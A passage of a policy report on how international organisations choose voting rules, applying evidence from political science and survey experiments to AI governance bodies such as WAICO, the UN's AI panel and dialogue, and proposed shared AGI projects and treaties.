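Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations, about 80% of those created in that period. They sorted the rules into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting.

Many organisations have several decision-making bodies and several rules. For these, Blake and Payton recorded the rule their highest body used for ordinary substantive decisions.

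Majority voting was the most common rule, but the choice depended heavily on the number of founders. Blake and Payton estimate that an organisation with five founders, none of them a great power, and no economic or security role has a 50% chance of adopting a unanimity rule. The chance falls to about 25% with 15 founders. With more than 40, it is almost zero, and majority voting is more than 90% likely.

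The table shows how other features change the estimates for an organisation of average size.

| Feature | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 percentage points |
| It deals with security | Unanimity | 48 points |
| It deals with economics but is not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 points |
| It regulates a commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | 30 points |
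| A great power is among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 points |

Blake and Payton explain these patterns by what each organisation needs. A bank needs rich members' money and a commodity body needs the largest producers, so those states can demand extra votes. When security or the national economy is at stake, governments want to be able to block decisions, but a large organisation would seldom decide anything if every member had a veto. The average level of democracy among the founders made no significant difference to the choice of voting rule.

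A shared compute body would resemble a bank because it would depend on the few members that have the chips. Past practice therefore suggests that its founders would choose weighted voting, while a standards body open to all states would use majority voting. But rules on dangerous AI models also concern national security, where states have tended to insist on unanimity.

Founders sometimes choose a rule mainly to attract one important member. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers. It did not want developing countries to outvote it, so the others agreed to a unanimity rule so that it would join.

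Weaker states that cannot get a veto appear to seek the right to leave instead. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those with weighted votes. Vetoes and exit clauses were also more common where the founders were more unequal in power. When governments negotiated the IMF treaty in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the right to leave would discourage the larger members from using their votes without restraint.

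Blake and Payton's categories are too broad to show how best to restrain a leading power. A body whose largest member has 60% of the votes and a body that caps every member at 20% both count as weighted voting. The data also cover only written rules, but many organisations usually decide by consensus. Blake and Payton reply that the written rule still matters, because members know who would win if they voted. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, takes most decisions by consensus, but its management has withdrawn loan proposals that would have lost a vote.

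Barbara Koremenos extended this kind of research from organisations to treaties in general. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she coded a random sample of more than 200 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half set up a procedure for settling disputes, and these tended to be the agreements that states had more reason to break. States seem to fit the terms of a treaty to the problem they face.

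### Why a successful body does not prove that its rule works

If founders choose voting rules to suit their circumstances, comparing organisations with different rules can be very misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 organisations have like-minded members and 50 have divided ones. The like-minded organisations succeed 90% of the time and the divided ones 50% of the time, whatever their voting rule. Because like-minded states trust one another, 40 of their organisations choose majority voting and 10 choose unanimity. Among the divided organisations, 10 choose majority voting and 40 choose unanimity. Organisations with majority voting would then succeed 82% of the time and those with unanimity 58%, even though the rule has no effect on success.

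A researcher who compared the two rules would find that 41 of the 50 organisations with majority voting succeeded (82%), but only 29 of the 50 with unanimity (58%). Majority voting would look better even though the rule had no effect. If unanimity raised every organisation's chance of success by ten percentage points, its success rate would still be only 68%, and the researcher would recommend majority voting, the wrong rule.

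A leading power chose in this way during the talks on the International Trade Organization, which governments planned in the 1940s but never established. According to Kaya (2015), the American officials who designed it at first wanted equal votes, which they thought suited its purpose better. When the negotiations went against them, particularly over countries with balance-of-payments problems, they proposed weighted votes like those in the IMF. They returned to equal votes once the draft treaty gave them most of what they wanted. Equal voting in the final draft is therefore not necessarily a sign of American restraint, because the United States accepted it when it had less need of extra votes.

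As with the Board of Peace, a large membership does not show that states trust a body's voting rule. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, calculate that voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs rich ones, relative to the size of their economies. Almost all low-income countries have joined anyway, perhaps because they may one day need the Fund's loans.

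### What a temporary seat does to public opinion

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a country whose influence changes while the organisation's rules stay the same. Economists have used the elected seats on the UN Security Council to study favouritism in lending, and researchers can also use them to study public opinion. *A Seat at the Table* (Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse, 2024) examined surveys taken in 15 countries shortly before and during their terms on the Council.

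In six of these countries, the share of people with a positive view of the UN rose by six or seven percentage points in their first year on the Council. But it also rose by about three points in 84 countries whose Council status had not changed. Clark and colleagues subtracted this trend and estimated that a seat raised the share by about four points. A different set of surveys, covering ten countries, gave an estimate of four or five points.

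People may have approved of their country's greater influence, or they may have read more favourable news. In 1,771 articles from *The Times of India*, the tone of coverage of the UN was slightly more positive during India's term in 2011 and 2012, and complaints about India's lack of influence became less common. Council members also tend to receive more aid and easier loans, which could improve opinion too. Countries usually campaign for these seats, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The 15 countries also included none from Africa.

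An AI body with rotating board seats might earn some goodwill in the same way, but four points is a modest gain. The study also does not show whether people would feel safer if the strongest members had less power, because the five permanent members kept their vetoes throughout.

### Consensus and majority voting in an experiment

An experiment deals with the selection problem more directly, because researchers randomly assign the rule each person reads about. *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) reports a survey of 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States, conducted in February 2016. Everyone read about a "Global Climate Conference" at which 190 countries negotiate cuts in emissions. The conference decided either by consensus or by majority, and its decisions took effect either automatically or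 only after the national legislature had approved them. About 400 people in each country read each of the four versions.

Anderson and colleagues then asked whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions. They found no significant difference between the versions on either question. They conclude that governments can give international bodies more authority than people commonly assume without a public backlash.

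The uncertainty ranges are wide, however. The largest change was from consensus with legislative approval to majority voting with automatic effect. In the United States, its effect on the share who thought the conference important was somewhere between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 13. In Germany, it was between a fall of 15 points and a rise of 3. The German results do not rule out a loss of 15 points, which would be a serious problem for a new organisation.

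The groups were too small to detect moderate effects reliably. If about half of respondents agree with a statement, comparing two groups of 400 gives roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference equally reliably would take almost 1,600 people per group.

Most respondents understood what they had read. About 21% of Americans and 15% of Germans answered at least one of three comprehension questions wrongly twice, and excluding these respondents did not change the result. But only the Americans thought consensus gave their country significantly more control than majority voting did. If the Germans did not see majority voting as a loss of control, their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to one.

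Of the respondents who considered the conference democratic, 65% gave its voting rule as one of the reasons. Yet the voting rule that respondents had read about made no significant difference to whether they considered the conference democratic. Those who thought it undemocratic or ineffective were less likely to see it as legitimate, whichever version they had read.

Using climate change as the test case may have hidden an effect, because many people already have firm opinions about it. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* describes a four-country experiment about the Security Council, the IMF and the UN's climate convention. How an institution worked affected opinions of the Security Council and the IMF, though no single quality was decisive. Opinions of the climate convention probably depended more on people's existing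 beliefs. Voting rules might therefore matter more to the public on some subjects than on others, and an experiment on climate cannot settle how people would judge an AI body.

### Who should have a veto?

In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera tested a wider range of rules. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research, in which respondents chose between versions of the UN that differed in several features at once. For example, a respondent might choose between a UN with binding environmental rules and vetoes for a few countries, and one with voluntary rules and no vetoes. The researchers combined the features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

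A survey experiment on the United Nations varied nine features, including the distribution of votes, the majority needed and the existence of vetoes. The researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, reports that respondents on average did not favour abolishing vetoes. People in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own country's veto, while people in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. Both groups supported giving vetoes to other major countries as well.

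These answers suggest that sharing a veto more widely may be more popular than removing it. A widely shared veto could be useful in an AI body whose members wanted protection from the United States and China. But each additional veto would also make deadlock more likely, and survey respondents do not have to deal with that deadlock.

In all six countries, the least popular option was making decisions binding only on states that accepted them. Opt-outs may therefore be harder to defend in public than in negotiations, where they help governments avoid unwelcome obligations. Respondents preferred binding decisions on important economic and environmental questions and wanted citizens to have a more direct role in choosing delegates. But their preferences also depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence.

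### Will voters in the leading power pay?

Public opinion in the leading power matters for a different reason, which is that its legislature may have to pay for the body. In *At What Cost?*, Brutger and Clark (2021) asked about 1,875 Americans in July 2020 whether their country should give more or less money to the UN or the World Bank. Before answering, one group read about American influence, which in the UN version meant the permanent seat and veto in the Security Council. A second group read about the cost to the US, which for the UN was about $10 billion, or a fifth of the UN's budget. A third group read both texts, and a fourth read only about the organisation's goals.

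Reading about the cost lowered support for funding by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and increased the share of respondents who wanted a cut by 7.5 percentage points. Reading about American influence raised support by 0.10 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Reading both texts had almost no effect.

The average combines different responses from conservatives and liberals. In the World Bank version, information about American influence had a more favourable effect on conservatives than on liberals, by 0.54 points. In the UN version, the gap was 0.32 points and less certain. Liberals tended to think that American dominance made an organisation less fair. The cost put off liberals more than conservatives, the opposite of what Brutger and Clark had expected. In a second experiment, conservatives supported higher funding to secure American influence, while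 liberals who learned that money bought influence preferred to cut funding.

An American government that accepted a cap on its voting weight might therefore please some voters and lose others. The experiment compared people who had just read about an existing veto with people who had not, so it did not test a cap. Voters could react more strongly to giving up a veto than to learning about one.

The table sets the main results side by side.

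| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | The country gained a temporary Security Council seat | Approval of the UN rose by about 4 percentage points |
| Anderson and colleagues | Consensus or majority voting, with or without approval by the legislature | No significant difference, but wide uncertainty |
| Ghassim and colleagues | Nine features of the UN, including vetoes | People supported vetoes for more major countries and disliked voluntary decisions |
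| Brutger and Clark | Information about American influence or costs | Influence raised support for funding by 0.10 points out of five, and costs lowered it by 0.16 |

The first two results do not necessarily conflict. Anderson and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect a four-point effect reliably. They also changed a rule that applied equally to every country, whereas a Security Council seat gives extra influence to the respondent's country. People may care more about their country's influence than about voting procedure, which would also fit what Ghassim and colleagues found. If so, governments in smaller states could more easily defend a weight cap by explaining how many votes their country would gain than by arguing that caps are fair.

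### From public opinion to joining

Citizens do not negotiate treaties, but their answers in survey experiments may be some guide to how officials would react. Brutger and Clark cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which the same treatment moved elites and the public in the same direction 98.1% of the time. But Clark and colleagues note that the public's overall opinion of international organisations tends to be more sceptical than that of elites in the same country. An experiment on citizens might therefore show which of two rules officials would prefer, but not whether they would sign the treaty.

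Public support in a survey also does not mean that a state will join. In a survey reported by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, between 75% and 82% of respondents in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary supported creating a democratic world government. None of their governments is trying to create one. In the United States, only 45% were in favour and 24% were strongly opposed, the least favourable result in any country surveyed. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* adds that support was lower in free countries than in less free ones, perhaps because people feared losing democratic rights. An AI body could likewise meet the most public resistance in the United States, the country whose chips it would most need.

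None of these experiments directly compared a cap on the strongest member's votes with a veto for weaker members, and none concerned AI. Researchers could run a more useful test by asking officials in middle-sized states about a compute body in which one member supplied 72% of the chips. They could randomly vary whether that member's votes were capped at 30%, whether decisions needed a double majority, and whether the data centres were on its territory, then ask how much money or equipment each official would recommend committing. No country has thousands of suitable officials, so each participant would have to judge several versions, as in the UN experiment. The answers would still be hypothetical, but the officials would be weighing a possible loss against the protection each rule offered.

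## How do the AI bodies founded so far take decisions?

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. More states signed over the summer, and by November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

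WAICO's tasks are limited to civilian AI and include matching countries that want AI technology with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source software and bringing members' rules and technical standards closer together. Unlike the European body EuroHPC, it will not own supercomputers. This makes it a loose standards body combined with an aid programme. China is clearly the leading power, with about two fifths of the members' combined population and probably more AI compute than all the others put together.

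### What the members signed

A legal analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the main articles.

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council takes the decisions, and there is also a Secretariat. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies |
| 6 | Chair | The Council elects its chair at its yearly plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" |
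| 7 | Quorum | Two thirds of all members must attend |
| 7 | Decisions | The Council decides by consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide |
| 9 | Budget | Members pay yearly contributions. The Council can also accept gifts, and the organisation can earn income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Any state can apply, and the Council approves applications |
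| 15 | Entry into force | Three states must ratify |
| 17 | Withdrawal | A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but it still owes its contributions |

Each member has one vote towards the two-thirds majority, so China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's. China accepted much less formal power here than in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has a veto.

Members' payments will be much less equal than their votes. The Council will set each member's contribution on the model of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of three units each, China would supply 31% of the regular budget and hold 2.6% of the votes.

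Gifts could raise that share considerably. WAICO can take money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. A third of the members could therefore block a Chinese company's offer of free training or software. But poor members would have little reason to block it, even if the gift tied them to that company's products.

### What the two-thirds fallback allows

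Because members can vote if they fail to reach consensus, no member has a veto. A small state can delay a decision while members seek consensus, but it cannot block the decision alone if the others are prepared to vote. The number of votes needed depends on how many states have ratified and how many of them attend.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if all vote | Votes to block if all vote | Votes to pass if only the quorum votes | Votes to block if only the quorum votes |
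|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 13 | 18 | 9 |

Magliveras says 13 votes are enough to pass a decision among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two thirds, so the minimum is 14. His concern is still justified, because 14 is fewer than half of the members. With 38 members, 18 could decide for everyone.

Abstentions could further lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. In UN practice, a member that abstains does not count as "voting". If WAICO's Council adopted the same definition, and 26 members attended but 11 abstained, ten of the remaining 15 could pass a decision on behalf of all 38 members.

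These low numbers favour members that can always send a delegate. China will have no difficulty attending meetings in Shanghai, but Dominica or Togo might. The founders could have prevented this by also counting absent members. The quorum gives some protection, since 13 of the 38 members can block a meeting by staying away, but they would have to coordinate.

If every member voted, China would need 12 other votes to block a proposal, and it could probably find them. SESEC's account of the founding lists 37 members, including nine from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group in which China and Russia are the strongest members. Those nine, together with Cambodia, Laos, Cuba and Nicaragua, would have exactly the 13 votes needed. Some of them, such as Kazakhstan and Pakistan, might not follow China on every subject, but China has much to offer them.

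Passing a proposal would be harder, because the same group would need another 13 votes. SESEC's list has 13 African members, so they could give China its majority or, if they all opposed a plan, block it on their own. No other region outside Asia has nearly as many members, since Latin America and the Caribbean have five and Europe has three. An African government that feared Chinese dominance would therefore have some protection, but only if almost all the other African members shared the fear.

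The possibility of a vote also puts some pressure on China, because 26 of the other 37 members could adopt a decision it opposed. They could elect a chair it disliked or reject a project it wanted. They could not make China pay for a project of their own, which limits what they could gain by outvoting it.

### Gaps in the rules

In June 2026, before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, checked whether fifteen AI initiatives had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, the same as two declarations that had no organisation behind them. They noted that nobody had yet settled who would fund WAICO and who would make its decisions. The July agreement settled both in outline but left much for the Council to work out.

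The choice of the Secretariat's head may matter most. Magliveras describes no procedure for it, and SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership. The Secretariat will probably run the service that matches members with suppliers, so its staff could favour Chinese firms without a Council vote. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, also headquartered in China, has had only Chinese presidents. If the Council chooses the head under its ordinary rule and every member votes, 13 members could reject a Chinese candidate, but they would find it harder to replace one already in office.

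Magliveras also does not describe a rule for amending the agreement. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. This default would protect a small member from new obligations, but it would also let China keep the present terms while others moved to new ones.

A lone objector loses the protection of consensus once members have exhausted "every effort" to agree, so somebody has to judge when that has happened. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define the chair's powers, and they could give the chair this decision. The chair could then call a vote after one afternoon or let talks run for years. The requirement to consider geography when electing the chair makes it less likely that one country will keep the post, but it does not rule out a chair who depends on China.

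The legal force of the Council's decisions is also uncertain. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding principles on AI without a new treaty, but members can ignore most of the functions he lists, such as aligning strategies and sharing good practice. If the Council later began adopting binding standards, the two-thirds rule would matter much more. An outvoted member that had joined for the training courses would have to choose between accepting the standards and withdrawing with a year's notice.

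The Council also controls who else may join, even though membership is formally open to all states. Thirteen members could keep out an applicant that might weaken China's position, such as India or Japan. The risk may be small, because China says it welcomes more members and would lose a lot of credibility by refusing one.

### Two acceptances out of three

WAICO cannot yet take decisions under these rules. China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Yicai's *China First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who called this proof of China's sincerity and commitment. Vesti.ru's *Agreement to Create a World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. No third state appears to have followed by early December. The delay means little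 so far, since many parliaments take more than a year to approve a treaty.

A third ratification would bring the agreement into force and let a three-member Council begin work. Magliveras warns that two members would then be a quorum and that a single vote in favour could be enough. A single vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. But any two of the three members could outvote the third, and two members meeting alone could decide anything they agreed on.

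China could in theory lose such a vote to Russia and the third member. A more likely danger for the other signatories is that the three would agree. They could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, appoint the head of the Secretariat and approve the first gifts before any other state had a vote. States that ratified later would inherit these choices. Once all 38 had joined, China would need only 12 allies to block a change to them, so ratifying early could give it an advantage that the voting rule does not.

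The founders could have avoided this by requiring, say, 20 ratifications. Signatories can still protect themselves by ratifying quickly or by asking the first members to postpone lasting decisions. Magliveras notes that the low threshold has the benefit of letting the organisation start early. A treaty that needed 20 ratifications might have taken several years to enter into force.

Guo's claim about sincerity is weak, because a host state gives up almost nothing by ratifying. China would have ratified even if it planned to use WAICO mainly to sell its technology.

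### Supporters, critics and absentees

Supporters of WAICO mostly talk about access to AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in the field. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023 and told the conference that AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. Equal voting fits that principle, but none of these remarks mentioned the two-thirds rule.

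Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. If all 1,000 places a year went to the other 37 members, each would get about 27. That would be useful for a small ministry but hardly enough to transform a country's AI industry. Access to cheap Chinese models is probably the larger attraction.

WAICO's openness also appeals to states that Western-led bodies would not readily admit. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compare it with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to human rights and shared democratic values. WAICO requires no such commitment. They consider this, together with its emphasis on development, WAICO's most distinctive feature. Critics could reply that a body with few common values will struggle to agree on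 meaningful rules, and Guey and colleagues accept that broad membership has this drawback.

SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards organisations, asks whether members, most of which have limited technical capacity, will have a real say or will simply adopt standards led by China. Poorer countries face a similar risk in ISO and IEC's AI committee, where a vote is of little use without experts who can assess a draft. A government that already runs its public services on Chinese software may also find the Chinese standard cheapest to adopt, even if it can vote freely.

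The United States seems to object more to China's influence than to the voting rule. In August, ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. After such a warning, a state would be giving something up by joining WAICO. Its decision to join could therefore be more informative, but mainly about how it weighed China against the United States.

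Apart from Japan, India is the most important Asian state outside the organisation. Its government does not appear to have publicly explained its absence. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests security concerns and India's ties with other powers as possible reasons. India had joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance in February. It also has a disputed border with China, where soldiers from both countries died in fighting in 2020. The article warns that India may lose influence over AI rules by staying out, particularly within BRICS, where Brazil, Russia, South Africa and several other members have signed.

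Among Southeast Asian states, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar signed on the first day, while Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste did not. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes this split more to differences in development needs, regulation and technology partnerships than to a choice between China and the United States. Singapore, for instance, needs less help with basic skills than Laos does.

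### Did equal votes win anyone over?

A state that distrusts China would be the best test of whether WAICO's rules reassure states. Vietnam is a reasonable candidate because of its long territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. It was absent on 16 July and signed on 31 July, alongside Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Togo, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The voting rule was the same on both dates, so it cannot explain why Vietnam waited. The delay may only have been due to paperwork in Hanoi.

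Vietnam might still have refused a treaty that gave China a veto, and so might Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa, which all trade heavily with China but do not want to take orders from it. Nobody can check this, since the 38 states saw only one version of the rules. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no country had announced its membership before the day of the signing, so there is no public record of governments changing their minds after reading the terms.

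The list of members offers little evidence that equal votes attracted states with strong reasons for distrust. No member of the European Union or the G7 has joined. India also stayed out, although it would have had the same vote as China and belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with nine of WAICO's members. Several of the absent states have their own technology or can buy it from the United States, so they had less to gain from joining and may never have studied the voting rules closely.

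The Board of Peace, whose chairman can overrule all the other members, attracted almost as many states as signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. Indonesia, Pakistan and Belarus joined both WAICO, where members have equal votes, and the Board, where votes hardly matter. This suggests that the three governments cared more about good relations with the leading power than about voting rules. In both cases membership cost little and withdrawal was fairly easy.

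China's acceptance of an equal vote is weak evidence of restraint. China gave up the chance to force decisions through the Council, but it kept control of its chips, models and export policy, so losing a vote would seldom hurt it. An exploitative power could accept such a rule almost as easily as a fair power could. The offer of technology gave doubtful states a reason to join, and equal votes may have removed one reason to refuse.

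Ratifications and payments will be better evidence than signatures, because a government that ratifies, pays its share and adopts a standard it helped to write has more at stake than one that only sent a minister to Shanghai. It would be even better evidence if members rejected a Chinese proposal and China stayed and kept paying.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations has two newer AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose anything on a member. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 by adopting a resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), without a vote.

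The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general issues an open call for candidates and proposes 40 of them, taking account of geography and gender. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel reviews the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and publishes a yearly report that does not prescribe policy to governments.

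The nationality limit allows each country at most two of the 40 experts, which works like a 5% cap on voting weight. The United States and China both have two. This is a severe limit on two countries that employ so many of the world's leading AI researchers, but it applies only to nationality, so a French or Indian scientist who works for an American company does not count towards the American limit. The separate limit on affiliations stops one company or university from filling many seats, but several companies from the same country could still do so together.

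Governments approve the key documents of the UN's climate panel line by line, but they do not approve the AI panel's reports this way, so a state can criticise a finding but cannot remove it. This gives weaker states some assurance that the reports will not simply repeat the views of the United States or China. They still have to trust the secretary-general, who chose the list of members from more than 2,600 candidates.

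In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

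The United States thus objected to the UN having any role at all, and a higher limit on American experts would not have resolved that objection. It also objected late, after the Assembly had created the panel without a vote. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments, as it has done with the World Trade Organization's appeal judges. In the General Assembly, a majority could approve them, and the panel began work despite American opposition.

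The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting for all UN members, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, sum up the discussion, so there is no binding decision that a strong member could control and weak members might fear. Magliveras is dismissive of both UN bodies because they cannot lead to binding law, and he sees this as an opening for WAICO.

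Among other tasks, WAICO's agreement requires it to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. Magliveras cites a suggestion that China will use the organisation to influence UN debates. If its 38 members agreed on a position beforehand, they would have a fifth of the General Assembly's votes. They would need 59 more for a majority of all 193 members, so China could not win there with WAICO alone. A common position might count for more in the Dialogue, where small delegations often have no prepared view and the co-chairs have to decide which opinions were widely held.

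## What voting rules have been proposed for a shared AI project, and would they reassure?

WAICO and the UN's two AI bodies leave companies and national governments in control of the most advanced models. Other plans would have states build such models together, or stop anyone from building them. No government has adopted any of these plans, but they raise the question, which WAICO's founders could avoid, of how many votes to give a member that owns most of the chips.

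Four questions apply to each plan: whether the leading power can pass a decision alone, whether it can block one alone, whether it can change the rules, and what happens if it leaves.

### An American majority with exceptions

The most detailed plan for a shared project is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found the project with eight allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. China could join later but not as a founder, because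 Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to found the project with it.

Votes follow ownership:

| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the limits on training and do not attack members | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | States only, not companies |

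Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. "Major" decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. They cover:

- which company builds the AI;
- limits on the aims it may have, for example to stop it being loyal to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
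- whether to pass the intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to exclude an applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of a shared project from real influence over a few decisions. Leaving the rest to Washington makes the plan easier for the US to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that countries' votes should have fixed, unequal weights. If every country had an equal vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Allocating votes by population would be dangerous after AGI, because a country might quickly multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and take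 control.

Most of the protection comes from the number of founders that must agree to a major decision. With 52% of the votes, the United States needs only another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. But it also needs the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them can block the decision.

The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this founder count and requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. If the shares set aside for non-members carried no votes either, the American figure would be 78%. Without the founder count, the United States could then take every decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission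 may be an oversight in a note that Forethought describes as work in progress.

The list of major decisions has gaps too. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The list omits both granting that approval and changing the limit, so the United States could approve an American company's training run and refuse a German one. The budget, senior appointments and the division of computing time are also ordinary decisions. Deployment is a major decision, but the draft does not specify whether that includes use inside the project, where a new model might help design its successor months before its public release. The draft also does not specify who decides whether a question is major, as Intelsat's 1971 treaty did.

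Some founders might not get a seat on the board of governors, which is limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight allies split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%. The Netherlands would have close to 1%, so it could miss out on a seat despite the leverage that ASML's machines give it.

### Kill switches and divided keys

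Forethought's proposal adds physical and technical safeguards to voting. Half the computing equipment would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for it. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights.

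Forethought does not specify whether one government could use the kill switches alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible design. Each country receives a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, whose chips run only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders, the chips could require at least four messages. They would then stop only if six or more governments withheld their messages.

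These devices are meant only to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeded. The divided key is the more useful one. Six allies could unlock the model without American consent and run it on the half of the equipment outside American territory, so the United States could not end a dispute just by shutting its partners out. But American technicians might copy the model while it was unlocked and running. A kill switch would not delete that copy, which could run on the many other chips American companies would own.

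Neither device does much about the ordinary decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfair division of computing time does a partner 1 unit of harm a year, while closing the project would do it 10. The partner would not use its switch, and Washington would know that, so small unfairnesses could continue for years.

Forethought thinks the United States might also refuse the switches and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the chips were divided in proportion to the founders' shares, the allies could destroy 22% of them, leaving the United States with 78%.

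### A council of two

A treaty against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would need the consent of the two countries closest to building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The institute fears that such AI would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips.

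An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. A technical body runs the system day to day, but either power can veto its decisions.

| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and budget | Decide together and pay the regular budget | May join a debate if the Council invites them |
| Medium-sized training runs | Inspectors from both must approve each one in writing | Need both approvals, even for a run at home |
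| Information | Receive everything the technical body collects | Receive what the Council considers appropriate in a dispute |
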